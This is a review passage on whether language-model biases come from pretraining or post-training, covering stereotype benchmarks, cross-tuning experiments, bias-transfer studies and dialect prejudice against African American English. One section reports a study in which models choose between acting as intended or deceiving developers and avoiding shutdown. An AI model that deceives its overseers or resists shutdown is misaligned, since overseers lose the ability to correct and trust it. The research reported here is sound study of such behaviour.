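An NIE of 1 means the patch fully restores the preference, and 0 means it restores nothing. Before post-training, the OLMo 2 model had a clean preference of 0.241 on the gender pairs. Noise reduced it by 0.096, to 0.145. Restoring the word for the group at the first layer gave an NIE of 0.70, so the preference recovered to about 0.145 + 0.70 × 0.096 = 0.21.

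The noise therefore removed only about 40% of the preference. It may not have fully hidden the word from the model. Or much of the preference may have little to do with the group, for instance because one of the two descriptions is a more common word. In that case the test overstates the stereotype.

The researchers then patched between models, inserting the saved clean activity of a base model into the corrupted run of its post-trained version, and vice versa. Activity from the other model restored the preference almost as well as the model's own, though it should have done so less well if post-training had changed how the model represents the group. For the group's word at the first layer, the NIE differed by at most 0.024 between the two sources of activity, and none of the differences was distinguishable from zero. The patterns at other layers were similar.

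This is good evidence that post-training preserved the representations the models use for these sentences, but it is less clear that stereotypes are unusually resistant to change. Post-training had barely changed the models' weights, so many other representations would probably have been interchangeable too. Activity at the first layer also mostly reflects which word is being read, and both versions of a model have to represent that. The study traced only stereotypes, so it lacks a useful comparison with a behaviour that post-training clearly changes, such as refusing dangerous requests.

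The strength of the preferences changed somewhat more than their location. The table shows the change from base model to post-trained model as a percentage of the base model's preference.

| Model | Gender | Race | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +8.1% | −2.6% | +14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +2.2% | −4.0% | +9.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.4% | −1.8% | −8.9% |

Most of these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. The exceptions are the two increases for profession and the increase for gender in OLMo 2. So post-training did not reliably weaken any of the three kinds of stereotype in these models, and it sometimes strengthened them.

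### Does debiasing have to happen in pretraining?

The tests have known faults. Human reviewers in *CrowS-Pairs* (2020) confirmed 80% of a sample of its items and 62% of a StereoSet sample. According to the survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), researchers later found that nearly half the items in these and two similar datasets were unclear about which stereotype they captured, and CrowS-Pairs now carries a warning about its reliability. *BanStereoSet* (2024), a Bangla version of StereoSet, had to correct sentences that compared unrelated groups or attributes, and others whose stereotypes were harmless or irrelevant. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) also describes considerable noise in both tests.

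Yahia and colleagues used a revised version of CrowS-Pairs that fixes some of the faulty pairs. The remaining faults affect the level of the scores more than the timing of changes in them. Every checkpoint was tested on the same sentences, so a sharp early rise still means that the model changed. But *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) points out that short, isolated sentences cannot capture biases that depend on context, and a model's preference between two sentences may not predict what it writes for a user.

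A model's open-ended writing can change even when its preferences between sentences do not. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked four checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B to write about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not state the person's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferred answers, and 3.14 times after training on tasks with checkable answers. If half the base model's characters had been women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to 76%. The model wrote about women more often across occupations, but it still associated some jobs with women more than others.

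The base model could only continue text, not follow instructions, so it needed a different prompt, which may explain part of the first increase. This difference cannot explain the later increases, because the three post-trained checkpoints all received the same prompt. The fine-tuning data were not an obvious cause either, since they contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones. Post-training can evidently change how a model portrays men and women without removing its occupational stereotypes.

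The post-training that Yahia and colleagues studied was also not designed to remove the stereotypes in these tests, so its failure to remove them is weak evidence about methods that are. In *BiasEdit*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained small auxiliary networks to adjust a few of a finished model's weights until it assigned equal probability to both sentences in a pair. In Llama 3 8B, this reduced the StereoSet score for gender from 72.25% to 49.18%, and for race from 65.01% to 53.51%. Two of the researchers, Xin Xu and Julian McAuley, also worked on the checkpoint study.

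The editing also reduced the model's language ability. On the gender items, it preferred a sensible sentence to a meaningless one about 82% of the time, down from about 96%. The networks had also learned from other StereoSet items, so the edits may have corrected the model's answers to this kind of test more than its stereotypes. Parihar, Parde and Liu (2026) used a gentler method in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*. They fine-tuned smaller models on gender-swapped sentences with enough added context to keep them natural, and report less gender bias with no loss of language ability. These results show that changes made after pretraining can lower the scores, but they don't show that the underlying associations are gone.

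In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) provide better evidence that changing pretraining can work. They trained small models on a corpus of about 100 million words, which took roughly 30 hours of processor time per model instead of more than 500. For every sentence with a gendered word, they added a copy with the gender reversed. If "nurse" appears near "she" 80 times and near "he" 20 times, it will then appear 100 times near each. This removes the imbalance that causes the bias, according to the co-occurrence explanation.

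The models trained on the balanced corpus showed clearly less bias on a combination of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and repeating the training with four random seeds gave similar results. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced bias only slightly, so the extra text does not account for the effect. Deleting toxic sentences also reduced bias, by more than deleting an equal number of harmless ones did. But when Trhlik and colleagues had a larger language model rewrite the toxic sentences, the improvement was surprisingly small, possibly because the rewrites introduced that model's own biases.

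These interventions may have succeeded more clearly than the 25 selections of text, which gave mixed results, because they targeted a suspected cause. Switching from one large web collection to another can leave the same associations in place. However, the models were small, and most learned to fill in missing words instead of writing text, so the researchers recommend repeating promising methods on larger models. They also reduced the scores by fine-tuning finished models, which is another reason to doubt that the scores can only be reduced during pretraining.

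*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examined a different unwanted trait, misalignment, in larger models and followed the effect through post-training. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights and gave them questions in which an AI system could either act as its developers intended or misbehave, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. When about 1% of the pretraining text consisted of synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, the rate fell to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

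The difference persisted after both models had received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read the extra documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Yahia and colleagues likewise found that tendencies from pretraining can outlast ordinary post-training. But a tendency acquired early may not need an early remedy. Adding the documents only in the final 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, with misaligned action rates after post-training of 15.2% and 13.2% respectively.

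The researchers trained each version only once, tested it with two-option questions, and did not measure stereotypes. Stereotypes may be harder to change because they involve many groups and associations, not just one kind of character like the AI assistant. The conclusion that debiasing must happen in pretraining also cannot apply to every bias, since some are almost absent from base models and arise only in post-training. For the stereotypes in these tests, pretraining is a promising place to intervene, but training on targeted data at a late stage might be enough.

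## Swapped fine-tuning data: how much bias comes from the base model

Yahia and colleagues could not rule out that the models had relearned their stereotypes, because they did not swap fine-tuning data between base models. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) made this swap in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to study 32 cognitive biases. These are systematic departures from rational judgement that psychologists first described in people. For example, a model shows the framing effect if it prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, although the two are equivalent.

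Itzhak and colleagues conclude that these biases come mainly from pretraining. Their results show that models with the same base resemble each other, but only slightly, and some biases followed the fine-tuning data instead.

### Two base models and two sets of instructions

The base models were OLMo-7B, an earlier relative of the models in the checkpoint study, and Google's T5-11B. Other developers had already fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and T5 on Flan, which presents more than 1,000 language tasks as single questions and answers. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on both collections, a method they call cross-tuning. They used three random seeds for each of the four combinations, which gave twelve models. They could then infer where the biases came from by checking whether models resembled each other more when they shared a base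 model or when they shared fine-tuning data.

Each test compares two versions of a prompt. In a test of anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, the model plays a manager who decides what share of some equipment to assign to a new procedure. The control prompt just asks for the share. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. If *c* is the answer to the control prompt and *t* the answer to the treatment prompt, then

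bias score = (*t* − *c*) / max(*t*, *c*)

A model that answers 50% without the anchor and 60% with it scores 10/60 = 0.17. A score of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and a negative score means it pushed the answer the other way. The researchers averaged 1,000 such comparisons for each of 30 biases and used a similar score for the other two.

The table shows three of the biases, each averaged over three seeds. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, measured here on logically valid arguments. Loss aversion means giving losses more weight than equal gains.

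| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Belief bias and the framing effect come from the base model. Swapping the fine-tuning data changes the belief score by at most 0.03, while swapping the base model changes it by about 0.3. Loss aversion appears in both models fine-tuned on Tulu-2 and in neither model fine-tuned on Flan, so it comes from the fine-tuning data.

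Other biases depended heavily on chance. The three T5 models trained on Flan scored 0.34, −0.37 and −0.51 on the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one owns. A researcher who trained only one could have reported a strong bias in either direction.

### How closely the models cluster

To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues listed each model's 32 scores as a bias vector and measured the distances between vectors. They then grouped the models by base or by fine-tuning data and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. If *a* is a model's average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the other group, its silhouette is

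*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

The score for a grouping is the average over all models. It approaches 1 when the groups are tight and far apart and is near 0 when they overlap.

Grouping the models by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by data and 0.014 for random groups. An algorithm that was free to choose any two groups also reached 0.104. With separate scores for each test scenario, grouping by base model still scored higher than grouping by data (0.066 against 0.034), and both results were statistically significant. The base model therefore mattered more than the data in this experiment. But a silhouette score of about 0.1 is low. Two models with the same base were only about 11% closer together than two with different bases, so most of the variation came from other sources, including the random seeds.

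Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis on six models that other developers had released, three based on Llama 2 7B and three on Mistral 7B. Some were fine-tuned on Tulu-2 and others on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base model and 0.014 when they were grouped by fine-tuning data. This agrees with the main result but adds little evidence for it, because there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, and even the best division would come up by chance one time in ten. One group, DICE, also trained all three Mistral models and none of the Llama models, so its training methods could account for some of the resemblance among the Mistral models.

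### A bias that the base models did not show

The base models had almost no belief bias. OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After their original developers fine-tuned them, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. If the bias came from pretraining, one might expect to see it before fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues explain its absence by a latent bias, a pattern that a model acquires in pretraining but that affects its answers only after fine-tuning. They assumed this latent bias when designing the experiment and did not measure it.

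The cross-tuning results give the idea some support. OLMo developed a negative belief bias and T5 a positive one whichever dataset they were fine-tuned on, so something about the base models must have influenced the direction. The base models' near-zero bias scores are also only weak evidence that they were unbiased. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge with four options per question, OLMo got 28.6% right before fine-tuning and T5 got 23.0%, about what guessing would give. A model that answers more or less at random will give the same average answer with and without an anchor, whatever it learned in pretraining.

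In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) found a related bias in base models that the chat format had hidden. They added cues such as "I think the answer is B" to questions and counted how often a model switched from a correct answer to the suggested one. Most base models rarely answered correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to switch from. When given the same questions as plain text, most base models often followed the cues.

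The researchers then fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering users, none of which contained a cue. In chat format, it now followed cues at least as often as a model fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Gupta and colleagues traced the effect to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. They took eight heads already identified in a different fine-tuned version of Llama and reset their activity to what it was without the cue. This reversed 54% to 73% of the changed answers, while doing the same to random heads reversed at most 3%. Latent bias would work in much the same way, although the study tested cues, not the biases in the cross-tuning experiment.

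Other evidence suggests that post-training plays a larger part. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), most base models almost never follow the cues that induce these biases. They do contain a weak internal direction related to cue-following, which alignment tuning makes three to five times stronger and also reorients. If so, the bias comes partly from the base model, but post-training does more than reveal it.

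Post-training can also create a bias that is nearly absent from the base model. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared how favourably seven model families treated different countries before and after post-training. In Qwen, a Chinese family, the spread between countries grew from 3.9 to 30.3 percentage points. Models from all three Western labs became less favourable to China, and models from three of the four Chinese labs became more favourable. The study attributes these shifts to post-training. However, each lab starts from its own base model, so this comparison cannot by itself exclude a latent bias in the base model. Fine-tuning a Western lab's base model on a Chinese lab's data would be a more direct test.

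Differences other than pretraining data could also explain why models with the same base behaved alike in the cross-tuning results. OLMo and T5 have different architectures and sizes, and the researchers trained T5 for about 16,000 steps and OLMo for about 5,500.

The fine-tuning method may also have exaggerated the base model's influence. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The resulting models learned most of the expected skills but did not fully reproduce the biases of the original fine-tuned models. T5 trained on Flan averaged 0.10 on belief bias, compared with 0.50 for the original. On the framing effect, the original fine-tuned versions of OLMo and T5 scored 0.35 and 0.44, a much smaller gap than in the table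 above.

The controlled experiment's main weakness is that it includes only two base models. Repeating the fine-tuning with different seeds helps measure how much the results vary by chance, but the twelve models still allow only one comparison between bases.

### The dispute over bias transfer

Three years earlier, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) had come close to the opposite conclusion in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. To test for bias transfer, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model that had learned to fill in missing words, for two tasks. One was to sort online biographies into 28 occupations, using a dataset of more than 400,000. The other was to identify toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The occupation classifier recognised male surgeons more often than female ones, even though the biographies contained no pronouns. The toxicity classifier flagged harmless comments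 that mentioned certain groups, especially comments containing the word "gay".

The researchers then altered the base model before fine-tuning. In one experiment, they estimated which directions represent gender in the model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for text) and subtracted those directions. This reduced the base model's tendency to associate occupations with pronouns, but the fine-tuned classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon when the surgeon was male. In another, they replaced all the weights with random numbers, which removes the effects of pretraining. The classifier became less accurate, but its gender gaps across occupations correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained version, so the fine-tuning data alone could evidently produce most of the pattern.

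A regression pointed the same way. It predicted the ratio between the classifier's success rates for women and men in each occupation from two quantities, the base model's bias and the share of "she/her" biographies in the fine-tuning data:

log(ratio) = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × base bias + *β*₂ × share of she/her + controls

A 10% increase in the share of she/her biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio. Reducing the base model's bias by as much as the debiasing method had for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5%. In the toxicity task, a 10% increase in toxic mentions of a group was associated with 6.3% more false alarms, while a large increase of one standard deviation in the base model's negativity towards the group was associated with 3.7% more. These comparisons depend partly on which changes one treats as equally large, but the difference in the occupation task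 is too great for that to matter much.

Correcting the fine-tuning data did not remove the bias either. When Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns within each occupation, the pretrained model's gaps barely changed. In the toxicity task, they removed every mention of the groups from the fine-tuning data. The pretrained model's errors still followed the old pattern, with a correlation of 0.93, but the correlation fell to 0.09 in the model with random starting weights. So pretraining and fine-tuning data could each produce the bias without the other, and correcting only one of them left it largely in place. The study supports this conclusion better than it supports the claim that the base model is unimportant.

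*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* found that reducing bias in the base model could help, since the reduction could persist through later fine-tuning. The study covered hate speech, toxicity, occupations and pronoun resolution. It used fine-tuning to reduce the bias, which may change a model more thoroughly than subtracting a few directions from its embeddings.

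### What a correlation can show

Steed and colleagues studied fine-tuning, but many developers now adapt a model only by writing a prompt. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) examined this case in *Bias after Prompting*. They tested four instruction-tuned models on 3,160 sentences, each containing a pronoun and two people with stereotyped occupations. The model must decide whom the pronoun refers to, a task called pronoun resolution. In half the sentences, the grammar allows either person. If a model picks the mechanic in 80% of sentences with a male pronoun and 30% of those with a female pronoun, its bias for mechanics is 50 percentage points.

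The researchers first measured each model's intrinsic bias by checking which occupation it assigned the higher probability as a continuation of the text. They then asked the same thing as a multiple-choice question, with or without worked examples. Across 40 occupations, the intrinsic biases correlated with those after prompting at 0.94 or higher in every model.

A high correlation means that the occupations kept nearly the same relative positions, even if the size of the bias changed. Suppose four occupations have biases of 60, 20, −20 and −60 points before prompting and 6, 2, −2 and −6 points afterwards. The correlation is 1, although the bias has fallen by 90%. In Llama 3 70B, the multiple-choice prompt reduced the average bias from 22.0% to 9.9%, but the correlation was still 0.94.

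A correlation also doesn't identify a cause, and Sivakumar and colleagues make no causal claim. Their two tests used the same sentences and the same weights, so the close match mainly shows that a model answers consistently when the wording changes. They also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, and the intrinsic biases correlated at 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. This comparison does cover a stage of training, but the biases also matched the proportions of men and women in US occupations, and the models could have relearned that pattern from the instruction data.

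The study reports correlations of at least 0.98 for age and at least 0.42 for nationality, but it compared only two age groups. Two points always lie on a straight line, so a correlation close to 1 or −1 is almost guaranteed for age unless the results vary a lot between runs.

A developer choosing a base model wants to know whether models with less bias before adaptation also have less afterwards. Answering that requires a correlation across models, and four models are too few. Llama 3 70B had the least bias both before and after prompting, but the other three started between 29% and 37% and all ended up at about 28%.

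### Prompts that were meant to remove the bias

Sivakumar and colleagues also tried several prompts designed to reduce bias. Asking for an answer free of stereotypes and having the model review its own answer both had little effect. Two other methods had larger effects. Causality-based prompting asks first with neutral placeholders in place of the original terms, then again with the terms restored. Anti-stereotype prompting begins with false statements that reverse the usual pattern, such as that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. The table gives the average bias, with the correlation to the model's intrinsic bias in parentheses.

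| Model | No remedy | Causality-based | Anti-stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 9.9% (0.94) | 6.0% (0.88) | 29.0% (−0.80) |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.8% (0.98) | 5.7% (0.69) | 18.1% (−0.62) |
| Falcon 40B | 28.2% (0.97) | 18.0% (0.93) | 15.5% (0.87) |
| Mistral 7B | 27.8% (0.98) | 16.4% (0.95) | 15.9% (−0.56) |

The paper reports the same results, to two decimal places, for Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with no remedy applied, so one set is probably a copying error.

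Causality-based prompting reduced bias in all four models, although it also lowered Falcon's accuracy from 93% to 77%. By the researchers' standard, which required a correlation below 0.7, it stopped bias transfer only in Llama 3 8B. That standard can mislead in both directions. Mistral's correlation was still 0.95 after its bias fell by about two fifths. In Llama 3 70B, the anti-stereotype prompt made the correlation strongly negative but nearly tripled the bias, because the model favoured the opposite stereotypes. For a developer who wants fair answers, the size of the bias is the better first check. The correlation is more useful for judging whether the original associations still affect the model's answers.

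### A mixed result from Bengali

Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, varied the fine-tuning data far more widely. They collected 19 Bengali datasets for sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. On each dataset they fine-tuned two base models, mBERT, which covers 104 languages, and BanglaBERT, which specialises in Bengali. They compared the 38 classifiers' scores on sentences that differed only in the gender, religion or nationality they expressed. One classifier scored a sentence about water and the environment 0.98 out of 1 with the Bangladeshi word for water, and 0.11 with the word common among Indian Bengalis.

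Some datasets produced the same bias with either base model. D18, for example, led both to favour Indian identities. With other datasets, the direction of the bias depended on the base model. D1 and D6 made mBERT favour women and BanglaBERT favour men, while D19 made mBERT favour Indians and BanglaBERT favour Bangladeshis.

The study covers 57 combinations, each pairing a dataset with gender, religion or nationality. In 37 of these, both classifiers had a clear bias, and the two biases had the same direction in 25. However, most classifiers built on either base model favoured men and Muslims, so about 22 matches would be likely even if the choice of dataset made no difference. A dataset's effect on one base model was therefore a poor guide to its effect on the other.

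Neither the base model nor the fine-tuning data alone explains these results. But Das and colleagues trained each combination only once, and Itzhak and colleagues found that changing only the random seed can reverse a bias, so chance may explain some of the disagreements.

### Prompts, light fine-tuning and full fine-tuning

The type of adaptation may explain part of the dispute. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so the model's associations unsurprisingly persist. LoRA changes the model only modestly, while full fine-tuning can change every weight. If so, the base model should contribute most to bias with prompting and least with full fine-tuning.

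In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) replaced the names in short biographies with names from other countries. When they gave a French runner the name Naoki Tsukahara, a version of the language model BART fine-tuned to summarize news wrote that he was born in Tokyo, although the text still described him as French. BART made this kind of error in 27.1% of summaries with Asian names, compared with 3.7% for African names and 2.8% for names from the Americas.

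The researchers also trained adapters, which are small added modules, instead of the full model. The overall error rate fell from 12.9% to 6.7%, so lighter fine-tuning produced less bias. Asian names were still the most affected, at 12.8%. Cleaner fine-tuning data reduced the errors too, but the countries with the most errors remained those whose names the base model most readily linked to a nationality. The correlation between the strength of that link and the errors ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across models and datasets. *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (2024) likewise found that adapters could give less political bias than full fine-tuning, depending on the type of model.

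One explanation is that the summaries used for fine-tuning taught BART to add facts that were not in the article, that full fine-tuning taught it to do this more thoroughly, and that the base model then supplied the nationality. If so, the fine-tuning data and method control how often the bias appears, and the base model determines whom it affects.

The content of the new data may therefore matter as much as the number of weights changed. Steed and colleagues trained their classifiers on thousands of labelled examples of the same task they used to measure bias, so the data could override much of what the base model had learned. General instruction data contain little about framing effects or whether to trust a believable argument, so the base model has more influence on the answer. Because the studies also differ in model size and in how they measure bias, researchers need to test this explanation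 directly by adapting the same base models to the same task with prompts, adapters and full fine-tuning.

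## Prejudice against African American English after human-feedback training

The data for human-feedback training may contain little that would correct a model's reaction to a dialect, just as general instruction data contain little about framing effects. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Nature, August 2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues found that language models judged people more harshly when they wrote in African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own grammar that is associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. Human-feedback training improved the models' direct descriptions of Black people but had no clear effect on this dialect prejudice.

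### How matched guise probing works

In the matched guise technique, which sociolinguists have used since the 1960s, people listen to recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers' character. If the content is the same, a difference in the ratings reveals an attitude towards the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues adapted the technique to language models and called their version matched guise probing.

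They began with 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", where "be" marks something that happens habitually. The translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as *A person who says "…" tends to be*, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each of 37 adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. For an adjective *x* and *n* pairs of tweets, the association score is

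*q*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ log [ *p*(*x* | AAE tweet) / *p*(*x* | standard tweet) ]

If a model always gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the AAE version and 1% after the standard one, the score is log 2 = 0.69. A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference. How common an adjective is in general doesn't change the score, because it affects both probabilities equally.

To measure explicit bias, the researchers used the same adjectives but named the person's race instead of quoting a tweet. They also repeated the dialect test with 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect. These tweets differ in topic as well as grammar. The paired and unpaired tweets gave mostly consistent results, so the main figures combine them.

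### Adjectives, jobs and verdicts

The study covered twelve model versions: four of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had received human-feedback training. GPT-4 associated African American English most strongly with the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named Black people directly, the top five adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

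The adjectives came from surveys in which Americans chose five words to describe an ethnic group. Hofmann and colleagues scored how closely each model's ranking matched the survey answers about African Americans, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and a random ranking averages 0.16. GPT-3.5's implicit associations scored 0.47 against the 1933 survey, 0.30 against 1951, 0.27 against 1969 and 0.23 against 2012. The other models they could score also matched the 1933 survey best.

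The models' closer match to the 1933 survey mainly shows how negative their associations were, not that they learned mainly from text of the 1930s. The top five words in 1933 included "lazy", "ignorant" and "stupid", while those in 2012 included "loyal", "musical" and "religious", so any ranking headed by insults will match the older survey better.

The models also associated AAE with less prestigious jobs. The occupations they linked most strongly to AAE included cook, soldier and guard, while those they linked to standard English included psychologist, professor and economist. However, an occupation's association with AAE explained only 19% of the variation in prestige, and for GPT-3.5 alone the relationship was not statistically significant.

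In hypothetical trials, the only evidence was a tweet presented as the defendant's statement. The models had to choose between acquittal and conviction for an unspecified crime, and between life imprisonment and death for a murder. The table shows how often they chose the harsher outcome. T5 could not take the first test because its vocabulary lacks the necessary words.

| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, standard | Death, AAE | Death, standard |
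|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | – | – | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

Across all models, the conviction rate was 68.7% for AAE and 62.1% for standard English, and the rate of death sentences was 27.7% for AAE and 22.8% for standard English. These rates do not estimate what would happen in a real trial, because no court decides cases this way and the models could not decline to answer or ask for evidence. The gaps between the dialects are more informative, because a model unaffected by dialect should not show them. But the gaps might be smaller if the model read a full case file, where the defendant's wording would be a small part of the text.

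Another objection is that the paired tweets differ in more than dialect. One translation renders "I'm finna go to sleep" as "finally going to sleep", although "finna" means "about to". Another replaces a form of a racial slur with "guy", and several add punctuation. These differences could account for some of the measured prejudice.

Hofmann and colleagues tested grammatical features of AAE separately, including habitual "be", "finna" and "ain't". Each evoked the stereotypes by itself, and texts with more such features evoked them more strongly. They also report that a general aversion to dialects or to nonstandard English does not adequately explain the results. Prompt wording mattered little, since the adjective scores from different prompts correlated at more than 0.7. These checks make it unlikely that poor translations or one odd prompt produced the main result.

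### What larger models changed

To compare models, the researchers calculated stereotype strength, the average association score of the adjectives in the 1933 stereotype minus the average score of the other adjectives. A positive value means the model leans towards the stereotype.

Larger models generally predicted AAE text better, but this did not reduce their implicit bias. In T5, implicit stereotype strength rose from 0.005 in the smallest model (60 million weights) to 0.113 in the largest (2.8 billion), while explicit strength fell from 0.088 to −0.091. RoBERTa's implicit bias also rose with size, from 0.118 to 0.166. GPT-2's barely changed, from 0.087 in the smallest version to 0.089 in one about thirteen times as large.

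Hofmann and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prejudiced against AAE speakers, though this held in only two of the three model families. The largest version did not have less implicit bias than the smallest in any family. If the harsh judgements came mainly from failing to understand the dialect, they should have weakened as the models' comprehension improved.

### What human feedback changed

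The study tests the effect of human-feedback training by comparing GPT-3, which had none, with its successor GPT-3.5, which did. It measures favourability as the average rating of the five most strongly associated adjectives, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Explicit favourability | −0.22 | 1.05 |
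| Implicit stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Implicit favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Both explicit measures improved by a statistically significant amount, but neither implicit measure changed significantly. The gap between explicit and implicit bias widened because explicit bias fell. The paper describes this as teaching models to conceal their racism. "Conceal" implies an intention that the data cannot show, although the two kinds of bias did respond differently to training. The comparison also covers only two models, and OpenAI probably changed more than the human feedback between them.

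The way raters give feedback offers a plausible explanation. A rater typically reads a prompt *x* and two answers, and picks the better one. Developers can use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score *r*(*x*, *y*), by minimizing

loss = −log σ( *r*(*x*, *y*₊) − *r*(*x*, *y*₋) )

Here *y*₊ is the answer the rater preferred, *y*₋ is the other one, and σ converts the difference in their scores into a probability. Suppose the prompt is a request to describe Black people and one answer is insulting. The rater can see the insult and reject that answer, so training makes such answers rarer.

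Suppose a user writes a message, *x*, in AAE to ask for career advice, and the two answers suggest becoming a cook or a guard. Both are polite and practical. To notice a bias, the rater would need to know that the model suggests becoming an economist when the same message is in standard English (*x*′). The rater never sees *x*′, and the loss compares only the two answers to *x*. More ratings of this kind would not add a comparison between the answers to *x* and *x*′.

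Hofmann and colleagues argue more broadly that developers filter explicit racism from training data and test for it because it is widely recognised, but few look for prejudice against a dialect. Raters may also share this prejudice, and their choices could then reinforce it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested reward models on paired texts in African American English (AAE) and standard English, and warn that unrepresentative preference data can introduce new biases. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) also found that reward models' preferences diverged between paired texts in the two varieties.

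### Preference training, measured before and after

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided the problem of comparing two commercial models by doing the training themselves. They started from the Llama 3 8B base model and trained it with three methods, using Anthropic's collection of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. RLOO has the model write answers and rewards those that a reward model scores highly. DPO and ORPO adjust the model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers applied matched guise probing before and after training.

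The base model already reacted to dialect, but differently from the older models. It associated AAE with both very unfavourable and very favourable adjectives, and standard English with neutral ones. None of the three methods changed this pattern much. Mistral 7B started with a different pattern, which also stayed largely the same. Training Llama for three passes over the data instead of one, or on two other preference datasets, made little difference. In the test with unpaired tweets, almost every model still associated AAE with less prestigious jobs.

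These results suggest that the models kept a bias they already had. The pattern was present before post-training, differed between the two base models, and stayed recognisable after both had trained on the same preferences. GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 had also shown dialect prejudice without any human feedback. The most likely source is the pretraining text, which Hofmann and colleagues say includes parodies of AAE, but neither study traced the bias to particular documents.

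Barnhart and colleagues considered whether the models had simply been trained on too little AAE. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to translate the preference data into the dialect, then trained one model on the translations and another on an equal mix of translated and original data. The overall pattern persisted in both models. A model trained on translated data still learns which of two answers to a prompt is better, and does not learn to treat the same message alike in both dialects.

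The researchers also found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, made the model's biases harder to change afterwards. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama on 100,000 instruction examples before DPO and trained another copy with DPO alone. The table shows the average change in the adjectives' association scores after DPO, with the standard deviation in parentheses. The implicit figures come from the paired tweets.

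| Training before DPO | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.175 (0.031) | −0.365 (0.232) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.053 (0.005) | −0.032 (0.005) |

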